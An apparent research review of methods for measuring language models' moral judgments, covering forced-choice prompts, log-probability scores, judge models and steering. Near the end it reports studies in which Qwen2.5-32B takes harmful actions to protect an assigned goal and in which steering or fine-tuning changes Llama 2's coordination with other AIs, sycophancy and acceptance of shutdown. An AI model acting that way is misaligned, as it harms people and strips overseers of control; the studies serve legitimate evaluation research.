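Here θ is the model's leaning in that dilemma, m is how far the wording shifts that leaning, and s is larger when the model's choices change more gradually with its leaning. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0.8, the two wordings give 99% and 95%, so the answers look robust. If θ is 0.1, they give 82% and 38%. So o3-mini's perfect consistency in the trolley case doesn't show that wording has no effect on the model. In the footbridge case, its share of yes answers ranged from 2% to 71%.

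### Advice, permissibility and famous cases

Someone who thinks that pushing the man is allowed but not required could answer no to "Should I push him?" and yes to "Is it morally permissible to push him?" GPT-4o-mini's rise from 7% to 92% might reflect that view. Himmelreich didn't ask whether pushing was impermissible, so the rise might also reflect a tendency to answer yes. The study calls the permissibility question "neutral" only because it asks about the act regardless of who performs it.

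To identify models that answer as act utilitarians would, researchers should ask whether the sacrifice is required. Also asking whether it is permitted would show which models answer that it is permitted but not required. Averaging the scores from the two questions would hide this distinction.

Even small changes in wording can change a model's answer. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several versions of the question of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In these tests, run in December 2022, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Krügel and Uhl later worked on the comparison of GPT-4o and o1-mini, which used one wording per dilemma.

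A prompt that names a famous case, such as "You know the Trolley Problem", may lead a model to repeat what it learned about the standard example instead of weighing the choice. Describing the case makes the options clear, and it eliminated o3-mini's refusals in the footbridge case. But a model can easily recognise a trolley and a footbridge from a description, so new dilemmas with the same moral structure would be a better test. Researchers would then have to check that the details still match, such as whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect, and they couldn't compare the results with existing human answers.

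### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt 1,000 times on 5 March and 100 times on 14 March. The share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI reported the same model version both times. On 5 March the share was between 30.0% and 30.4% in every quarter of the session, so random variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o evaded or refused the question, which rose from 49% to 69%. Among clear answers, the share of yes fell from 59% to 45%, but the second figure is based on only 31 answers and has a 95% interval of 29% to 62%. The share of yes was 57% in Pfeffer and colleagues' earlier data. These results are strong evidence that GPT-4o became less willing to answer this prompt, but only weak evidence that its moral leaning changed.

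OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model. Himmelreich didn't record the "system fingerprint", a code in each response that identifies the configuration behind it, and so couldn't check. Researchers can record this code and repeat the test on several dates, but this makes a study slower. The code can show that something changed but not what. Running a fixed copy of an open-weight model avoids the problem.

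### Other models and explicit instructions

Researchers can also test the format by telling a model which theory to apply, which should change its choices if they reflect the theory. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, either without a moral instruction or with one of three. The deontological instruction treated human dignity as absolute and forbade weighing lives against each other. The utilitarian one told the model to save as many lives as possible, and the third asked for a balance.

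| Instruction | GPT-4 chose to intervene | o3-mini chose to intervene | GPT-3.5 declined to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 24% |
| Deontological | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Balance both | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Utilitarian | 87% | 82% | 5% |

The deontological instruction had a large effect on o3-mini but a small one on GPT-4, which always pulled the lever in the basic trolley case whatever its instructions. But in the footbridge case, the same instruction stopped GPT-4 from ever pushing the man. An instruction's effect on a model in one dilemma is therefore a poor guide to its effect in others.

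Engel and colleagues counted refusals as decisions not to intervene. This makes GPT-3.5 appear to follow the deontological instruction when it mostly refused to choose. They also published the refusals separately.

The three models together chose to intervene 64% of the time when given no instructions, compared with 52% for people, and Engel and colleagues concluded that the models were more utilitarian. Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in their moral dilemmas. The two studies used different dilemmas, models and human samples, and a tendency to answer "no" could have affected the second study's results. Together, the studies give little support to any general claim that language models are more utilitarian than people.

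Results also vary between dilemmas and between versions of a model. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet switched between utilitarian and deontological choices across 12 scenarios. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-3.5. Both approved more readily of indirect harm, such as pulling a lever, than of personal harm, such as pushing someone, but the difference was far larger in the later version.

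### Whether forced answers predict open ones

Forced-choice tests differ from ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely give it two options and forbid it to explain. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues raised this objection to tests of models' political opinions, after finding that models answered differently in multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether the objection also applies to values. They had small models from five families choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, and inferred from the choices how much weight each model gave to values such as honesty and privacy. The models then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values they most preferred. Preferences inferred from the choices correlated only weakly with those inferred from the order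 of the arguments. But preferences from the 5-, 10- and 20-argument answers often correlated weakly with one another too, so the forced choices may not be the main problem. Using different measures for short and long answers may also have lowered the correlation.

Huang's more recent results are more favourable to forced choice. The models read a dilemma and two possible courses of action, then stated a decision in their own words. A language model acting as judge recorded which course they had chosen, if any. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' own ratings of how acceptable each course was. Forced choices agreed with both the stated decisions and the ratings once Huang averaged over opposite wordings.

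This is good evidence that a balanced set of forced choices can recover the decision a model would state in prose. It doesn't show that a single yes-or-no question can do so, or that the model would make the same decision in an ordinary conversation. Huang's prompts still named two courses of action and asked for a decision. A user's question might do neither, and the model could then suggest a third course or leave the decision to the user.

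## Reading the probabilities behind an answer

Sending a model the same forced-choice question 1,000 times shows how often it picks each option. Researchers can sometimes get nearly the same information from one call, because the model calculates a probability for every possible next word before it outputs one. They can also read these probabilities from a judge model, or use them to score an answer that someone else wrote.

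### From logits to log-probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens.

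Suppose a model has to answer a dilemma with A or B, and its vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.72 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.18 | −1.72 |
| I | 0.0 | 0.10 | −2.32 |

The third token might begin "I can't help with that." The log-probabilities of A and B differ by 1.4, as their logits do, because both probabilities have the same denominator. This difference is the log-odds of A over B. Leaving out the third token and rescaling the other two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A 0.80 and B 0.20.

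The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. The text's log-probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Researchers build three scores from these numbers, and they are easy to confuse because people call all of them "logit-based":

| Score | Whose probabilities | Probabilities of what |
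|---|---|---|
| Log-odds between options | The tested model's | The labels of the options |
| Probability-weighted rating | The judge's | The numbers on the rating scale |
| Likelihood ratio | A scoring model's, under two different prompts | Every token of a finished answer |

### How strongly the tested model leans

For a forced choice, the score is:

leaning = log P(utilitarian option) − log P(deontological option)

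A positive leaning favours the utilitarian option. As with printed choices, researchers ask the question in both orders and average the results.

| Order | P(utilitarian) | P(deontological) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian option first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Deontological option first | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| Mean | | | 0.49 |

A mean of 0.49 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.49)) = 0.62. Half the gap between the two orders is 0.90. This is the position effect, or how much an option gains from coming first. If the first option is always labelled A, the 0.90 also includes any preference for that letter.

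At temperature 0, this model would choose the utilitarian option when the options are presented in one order and the deontological option when they are reversed. A researcher who saw only those two answers would probably conclude that the model had no leaning. The probabilities show that position matters more than content here, but the model still leans slightly towards the utilitarian option.

The mean should be reported with the position effect. A model with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in the two orders has a mean of 0, as does a model with 0.50 in both, but their position effects are 2.94 and 0. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, similarly distinguish certainty (how reliably a model picks the same action when the question stays the same) from consistency (whether it picks the same action when the question is rephrased). They gave models about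 1,400 dilemmas in three phrasings and both orders, and estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling. A model that always chooses the first option is certain but inconsistent. They interpret low certainty with high consistency, as in the 0.50 example, as the lack of a strong opinion. In ambiguous dilemmas, most models were uncertain, but four large proprietary ones had clear preferences that stayed the same across phrasings.

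Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) point out in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* that averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. In the worked example the difference is small, 0.62 against 0.60. If the probabilities were 0.999 and 0.30, averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability would give 0.95, because the near-certain answer dominates, while averaging the probabilities would give 0.65. The average probability is the better estimate of how often users would get the utilitarian answer if half of them saw each order. Averaging the log-odds makes sense as a measure of leaning if position adds a constant amount to the log-odds.

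Log-odds also show changes that hardly affect the printed answers. When a model's probability of approving an act rises from 0.01 to 0.03, its log-odds rise by 1.12, but the model would still disapprove 97 times out of 100. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses log-odds because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the test examples. Measuring such small shifts precisely by sampling would take thousands of calls. The shifts may not matter, since few users would notice them.

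Researchers who compare log-odds with sampled answers have to allow for temperature, which divides the log-odds before the model picks a token. If the log-odds of the utilitarian answer are 1.39, the model gives that answer 80% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.7.

### Which words count as an answer

When the options are labelled A and B, researchers read the probabilities of two tokens. If the model can answer in ordinary words, they have to decide which words express each verdict. Shi adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable" and "Yes", with and without capitals, and compares the total with that for "Unacceptable" and "No". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 14 approving and 14 disapproving words, each a single token in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma vocabularies. A longer list covers more of the ways a model might answer,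 but this one includes "great", "sensible" and "foolish", which can express non-moral approval or disapproval.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits* also includes a pair of questions in a model's results only if the score is at least 0.02 higher for the permissive version than for the restrictive one. This check is useful because researchers have no reason to trust a score on subtler differences if it doesn't reflect one this plain.

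Answers longer than one word need a different calculation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) defines the probability of an action as the total probability of all token sequences that express a preference for it, averaged over several forms of the question. Nobody can list every such sequence, so researchers sample answers and classify them, as Shi and Scherrer did.

### The judge's spread over the scale

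When a judge rates an answer from 1 to 7, it gives some probability to each number. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for a 3, 0.1 for a 4 and 0.6 for a 5. At temperature 0 the judge prints a 5. The probability-weighted score is:

0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.3

Averaging many runs at temperature 1 would give roughly the same number. If all of a model's answers had this spread, their printed scores would average 5 and their weighted scores 4.3, so the choice of score can affect the model's average as well as the ratings of single answers.

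In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used this kind of score to test how well steering could produce 50 behaviours, including personality traits and talking like a pirate. Their judge, GPT-4.1, produced a single token at temperature 0, and they retrieved the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. They combined the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to 100 into a score. They treated the rating as missing if the numbers' total probability was below 0.25 or the judge refused.

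Twenty tokens can easily cover a 7-point scale but not one with 101 numbers, where they may miss part of the judge's spread. The cut-off is also lenient, because a judge could give 0.70 of its probability to words that begin a refusal or a comment, and the remaining 0.30 would still produce a score. A stricter cut-off would discard more answers, perhaps mostly the ones that are hard to classify, so researchers should report how many they discard.

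Fairly good evidence suggests that weighted scores judge quality better than printed ones. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of responses where people had preferred one. The weighted mean picked the preferred response more accurately than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges rated each response separately, on a scale from 1 to 9 and without explanation, using the weighted mean raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

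Most of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The weighted scores ranked the preferred response higher on 72% of those pairs, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points gained. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. Weighted scores should therefore help most when researchers want to rank individual answers and the judge's printed ratings bunch together.

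*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found, using six small judge models, that weighted scores usually tracked human ratings better than the most likely score did. The study compared five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale, including 1–7, was the best in at least one combination, so no length is a safe default. Weighting also brought Licht and colleagues' political ratings closer to human scales. None of these studies asked a judge to identify a moral theory.

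Asking the judge for an explanation first reduces the benefit of reading the probabilities. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, the spread of GPT-4o's separate ratings on RewardBench was less than half as wide when it wrote an explanation first. Once the judge has written an argument for one score, the other scores become unlikely. With weighted scores, judges that rated without explaining did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. But spotting a rule-utilitarian argument may take more thought than picking the better of two responses, so researchers should test ratings with and without explanations on a sample that people have scored.

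A weighted score, like an average over repeated runs, can hide a split between rating the verdict and rating the reasons. The probabilities of the individual ratings are more useful here, since a single call could show separate peaks at 2 and 6 for the constructed footbridge answer.

### Which prompt fits the text better

A likelihood ratio starts from a finished answer. Researchers give a scoring model the dilemma with an instruction to answer as a utilitarian, and calculate how probable the model finds the existing text. They repeat this with an instruction to answer as a deontologist. The score is:

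log ratio = log P(text | utilitarian prompt) − log P(text | deontological prompt)

The scoring model generates no text, and there is no rating scale. If the scoring model wrote the answer and was equally likely to have been given either prompt, the ratio is the odds that it was given the utilitarian one. A natural-log ratio of 2 therefore means odds of about 7 to 1.

These invented figures show how the constructed answer might score:

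| Part of the answer | Utilitarian prompt | Deontological prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would not push him." | −6.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| "If people could be sacrificed whenever the numbers favoured it," | −30.0 | −29.7 | −0.3 |
| "no one could feel safe." | −9.0 | −10.5 | +1.5 |
| Whole answer | −45.0 | −44.2 | −0.8 |

The total means the answer is about twice as likely under the deontological prompt, because the refusal outweighs the appeal to safety. Researchers can leave out the first row to score the reasons alone. The total is then +1.2, which favours the utilitarian prompt. They can also see from each token's contribution which words decided the result.

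Length is a serious problem for this method. If each token adds 0.05 to the log ratio in favour of the utilitarian prompt, a 50-token answer has a log ratio of 2.5, or odds of 12 to 1. A 200-token answer that repeats the same point, also averaging 0.05 per token, has a log ratio of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, without being any more utilitarian. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes that case, but then neutral text lowers the score. Adding 150 neutral tokens to the 50-token answer cuts its score per token from 0.05 to 0.0125, though the argument hasn't changed.

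Style can also distort the scores. Features that both prompts make equally likely, such as good grammar, cancel out. But if the utilitarian prompt sounds like an economist, any answer with words such as "expected" and "outcome" will fit it better, even if the answer argues from a right. Using several paraphrases of each prompt, matched for tone and length, would reduce this effect. Researchers could then measure how much of it remains by scoring the sets of answers described earlier, which pair each kind of argument with each kind of vocabulary.

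The two prompts must also lead the scoring model to write differently. Xu and Sun found that instructions separated Kantian from utilitarian reasoning in three small models, which is encouraging. No published study appears to have tested likelihood ratios against human ratings of moral answers, so the method is reasonable but still has little evidence behind it.

### When the first token isn't the answer

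Reading the probabilities of A and B assumes that the model is about to answer with a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the one the model chose in its written answer in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but a considerable part had other causes. In five of the six models, reordering the options changed the written answers less than it changed the first-token choices.

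Showing the model an example of the format increased the mismatch between the first-token method and the written answers. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. These are old models, and newer ones follow format instructions better, so the mismatch may now be smaller.

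Even a token that looks like an option can mean something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the article "A" rather than option A. It proposes starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "My answer is" and reading the next token.

That may not be enough. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict how particular people would answer political surveys. They changed the order of the options and whether the options had letters, then used a version of kappa to measure how consistent each method's responses were. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.32 with a fixed opening. It was 0.74 when the model had to print a valid option, and 0.76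 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text. *QSTN* (2025), which introduces software for giving questionnaires to models, advises against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. Sensitivity to letters and order would also harm measurements of moral verdicts, although predicting someone's vote is a different task.

Printed answers also have problems. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), researchers asked six open-weight models to answer a moral questionnaire with a number from 1 to 6. One model wrote Norwegian prose instead, and another mostly repeated a single digit. The researchers switched to reading the probabilities of the six digits and rescaling them to add up to 1.

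Rescaling always produces a score, even when the model was very unlikely to print a digit. If the six digits have a total probability of 0.001 and words have the other 0.999, the rescaled distribution describes answers that the model would give about once in a thousand runs. Researchers should therefore report the total probability on valid options and read some of the written answers when that total is low.

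Labels also affect the model's internal activity. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate Llama 2's activations by answer letter (A or B). They also found that training the model on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't carry over to its open-ended answers. A change in letter probabilities is therefore weak evidence of a change in what a model writes.

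The most informative comparison comes from Jaipersaud and Creager, who gave Qwen2.5-32B conflicts in which it had to cause harm or give up an assigned goal. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after they inserted the letter for the harmful option into the conversation, and about 3% of the time after they inserted the other letter. The letter predicted the action much less well when the model didn't have to choose one first. In 94 fictional scenarios, the letter probabilities implied a harmful choice 37.5% of the time. Among answers that settled the conflict, 52.1% were harmful when the model described its next action in a sentence, and 84.9% were harmful when it had to call a software tool.

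### Exact numbers and what they measure

A log-odds of 0.49 is more precise than "the model chose A", but no more valid. The probability of "No" tells us no more about why a model refuses to push than a printed "No" does. If a judge mistakes rule-utilitarian arguments for deontological ones, a probability-weighted score of 2.13 is as wrong as a printed 2.

Half of the questions in Shi's study cite a social rule before asking whether an act is acceptable, and the other half mention the effects on those involved. Shi calls these framings "rule-based" and "consequence-based" rather than "deontological" and "utilitarian", because a difference in a model's responses shows only that it distinguishes two ways of asking.

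Large shifts in log-odds can also mean little. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B at moderate strength along a direction that separated the two framings, which changed the log-odds by 1.72 on average. Two random directions changed them by 0.78 and 0.64, so steering can shift log-odds by that much even when the direction has no moral meaning. At full strength, the average shift for one group of questions was over 2, but the share of answers matching the benchmarks' labels rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

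A judge also needs to be calibrated, meaning that ratings it gives a probability of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured something close to this with the squared error of the judges' confidence (lower is better). On one benchmark, it was 0.097 for GPT-4o's weighted scores and 0.145 for its printed scores. Moral answers have no answer key, but researchers with many readers could collect the answers that a judge rates as utilitarian with a probability of about 0.6 and check whether about 60% of readers agree.

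### Models that reason first

With a reasoning model, the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose 70 of 100 reasoning passages end by favouring the sacrifice, after which the utilitarian option has a probability of 0.99, and the other 30 end by rejecting it, after which the probability is 0.01. A single run will show a probability close to 1 or close to 0. The model's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Estimating it requires many runs, and counting the choices printed in those runs works just as well.

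Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities after the reasoning had ended, and found that token-probability methods were especially prone to invalid responses with reasoning models. Researchers can sometimes switch reasoning off, but then they are measuring a different configuration from the one many people use. Samway and colleagues found that reasoning before the choice changed how often models saved the larger group.

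### Which models still show their probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, including those for a text that someone else wrote. With a hosted model, researchers depend on the company for this access, and companies have been restricting it.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that log-probabilities had stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault, and a reply on the forum said it was intended for all Gemini 3 models. Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict, and neither thread covers Gemini 4.

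Access to log-probabilities from OpenAI's models depends largely on whether the model is reasoning. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts listed log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. In March 2026, users who tested GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that all three returned log-probabilities, but that requests for two or more alternative tokens often failed on 5.2 and 5.4. These failures are a problem because calculating log-odds requires the probabilities of both options. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed data format.

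According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities still require reasoning to be off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't provide them. The evidence for Anthropic's models is older. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that Claude 3.5 offered no log-probabilities, while GPT-4o returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer labels.

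Researchers should send a test request to check that a hosted model returns probabilities before they design a study around them, and save the raw values in case access ends. If the model returns none, they can still estimate its leaning by sampling answers at temperature 1, with the options presented in both orders, and counting how often it picks each one.

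## Whether the measures agree about the same models

Two measures of the same property should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Few studies have tested this on moral answers, and the ones that come closest mostly compare a measure of verdicts with a measure of reasons. Those two measures could both be accurate and still correlate weakly, because models that reach similar verdicts may give different reasons. A low correlation between two measures of verdicts, however, means that at least one of them is inaccurate.

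### Choices and reasons in the car dilemmas

Samway and colleagues scored each model on the share of its choices that saved the larger group and on its balance of consequentialist and deontological reasons. The two scores correlated at −0.166 across models, so models that saved the larger group more often didn't give more consequentialist reasons. If this comparison covers the 57 models in the paper's main chart, the 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.10, which rules out a strong positive relationship. Random error probably doesn't explain the lack of a positive correlation, because when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for nine models, each score correlated at 0.90 or more, on average, between wordings.

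A better explanation is that only the balance-of-reasons measure includes the 320 dilemmas with groups of equal size. Neither choice saves more people in those dilemmas, so there is no utilitarian verdict for the reasons to match.

Pooling the dilemmas also hides opposite trends. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, saved the larger group more often (correlation 0.674). Their reasons were more consequentialist when the groups were unequal (0.426) but more deontological when the groups were equal (−0.629). If MMLU scores were the only link between choices and reasons, the two would correlate at 0.674 × 0.426 = 0.29 in the unequal dilemmas and at −0.42 in the equal ones. The real figures could be quite different, partly because only some of the models had MMLU scores. A fair comparison would use only the unequal dilemmas, and the existing data are enough to make it.

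The two scores also moved in opposite directions when models reasoned before deciding instead of afterwards. The models saved the larger group more often but gave more deontological reasons. Both can be true at once. Suppose the car can spare either one doctor or five criminals:

| | Saves | Reason | Score for the choice | Score for the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides first | The doctor | Doctors contribute more to society | 0 | +1 |
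| Reasons first | The five criminals | All lives are equal, and five is more than one | 1 | −0.33 |

The second answer scores as deontological because the judge's first label would be "Egalitarianism". But believing that a criminal's life is worth as much as a doctor's is also a good reason to save the five. The score for choices is flawed too, because a utilitarian would spare the doctor if they expected the doctor to save more than five lives.

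Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations with groups such as doctors and criminals, then construct a consequentialist justification. They didn't test this directly, but they found that the reasons models wrote before deciding were more strongly related to their choices than the explanations they wrote afterwards.

Other changes moved both scores in the same direction. The averages in the last two rows are calculated here from the published pairs of models.

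| What changed | Share saving the larger group | Balance of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons before deciding instead of afterwards | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| A reasoning model replaces a similar ordinary model (6 pairs) | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Developers add preference training (16 pairs) | +0.04 | +0.05 |

Preference training teaches a model to write the kind of answer people or other models preferred. The two scores moved the same way in 10 of the 16 pairs and opposite ways in three, and in the other three the choices didn't change. Twelve of the pairs share a starting model, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent pairs would be. Still, the table shows that a researcher can't predict from one score which way the other will move.

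### Justifications that don't fit the action

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looks for mismatches between the justification and the chosen action within single answers. Thirteen models answered six dilemmas under three kinds of prompt, three times each. The dilemmas included the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his wife's life. A judge assigned each justification to one of Kohlberg's six stages, and the researchers classified the chosen action as breaking or following a rule.

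Overall, stages and actions were fairly closely related, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But some models repeatedly gave justifications from the top two stages for actions that the paper describes as more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Cramér's V measures association across all the answers, so it doesn't show what share of them had a mismatch.

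Whether stages and actions should have matched is debatable, because Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their choices and thought that people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal. According to the paper, top-stage reasoning should go with breaking the rule, but a model could refuse on principle to break a promise.

The dilemma also influenced actions much more than stages. Nearly all answers broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise cases, and nearly all followed it in a case about a doctor telling the truth, but the average stage only ranged from 5.28 to 5.61. Some of the overall association could therefore come from differences between dilemmas. A more direct test would have readers judge whether each justification supports the action beside it.

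### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 500 short moral cases. Three people from a pool of five labelled each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another (88.1%).

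For three of the five kinds of case, people and models also chose reasons from a list. The first two rows below give the average overlap, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number that either chose. The last two give the share of identical choices.

| | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind judgments of excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 |
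| Why an excuse is good or bad | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.648 |

Comparing the 0.35 with the 88% for verdicts would be misleading, because a verdict has two options, while annotators could pick several principles from a list of ten. People didn't agree much on the principles either, and the models' overlap with people is only 0.03 to 0.10 lower than the overlap between two people. The last column also includes four smaller open-weight models, which may have lowered its values.

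The kinds of reason they chose are better evidence of a real difference. In one case, someone says he needn't pay a toll because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the most common classification was "irrelevant" among the annotators (37.9%) and "morally wrong" among the three leading models (57.0%).

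Those three models also agreed with one another about the principles behind everyday wrongs far more (0.687) than models agreed with people. This is one more reason not to validate a language-model judge only against another language model.

Machidon and colleagues didn't classify the reasons for their utilitarian cases, in which annotators chose the option with the greater overall welfare. Their results therefore don't show whether models that give utilitarian verdicts also give utilitarian reasons.

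### Contradictions within one measure

Two measures can also disagree because the model's answers are too unstable for either to capture. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three fairly small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on four scenarios. Each scenario had nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, without naming the theories. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers to prompts from the same theory.

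They found contradictions in 9 of the 36 deontological pairs (25%) and 7 of the 36 utilitarian pairs (19%). The paper gives the utilitarian rate as 22%, which doesn't match its own table. The highest rate was 7 of 9 pairs (78%), for deontological prompts about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband.

These rates probably overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. One of the prompts about the mother described lying as a violation of a universal duty, while another described honesty as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. The prompts favored opposite answers, so a change in the answer partly measures how suggestible the model is.

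Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In a printed example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences according to one of Llama's answers, and on weighing honesty against harm according to another. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this pair as a conflict, although someone could easily believe both. Every answer was free text, so the study can't show whether a model that contradicts itself in prose would be more consistent in a forced choice.

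### Steering as a test of the measures

Researchers can also steer a single model and check whether the change shows up in two measures. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B in 2023. They gave the model questions ending in the answer letter for a behaviour, then the same questions ending in the letter for its opposite, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity to get a steering vector. They then ran the model with the vector subtracted, with no vector, and with the vector added.

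The three figures in each table cell are for subtracting the vector, not steering, and adding the vector, in that order. The ratings come from prompts that use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Probability of the matching option | GPT-4's rating of open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
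| Hallucination | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown (labelled "survival instinct") | 0.27, 0.34, 0.62 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

For all seven behaviours, both measures were higher with the vector added than with it subtracted. The sizes of the two changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), but seven behaviours are too few to estimate this well. For refusal, the probability of the refusing option more than doubled, while the rating rose by only 0.02. Compared with no steering, adding the vector made the model less likely to pick the sycophantic option but made its open answers more sycophantic. The same happened with immediate rewards.

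Fine-tuning, which retrains the model instead of adding a vector, produced even larger disagreements. Training the model to choose the refusing option raised the probability of that option to 1.00, and training it to choose the other option lowered that probability to 0.00, but the ratings of the open answers were 5.34 and 4.34, respectively. Training against accepting shutdown hardly moved the probability (0.34 to 0.35), but the rating fell from 4.75 to 0.

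Most of the open questions were the multiple-choice questions without their options, so a change of topic can't explain these gaps. Either the model behaves differently when it sees options, or GPT-4's ratings missed changes in the text. The first explanation is more likely, because GPT-4's ratings closely matched the researchers' own scores on a sample they checked by hand.

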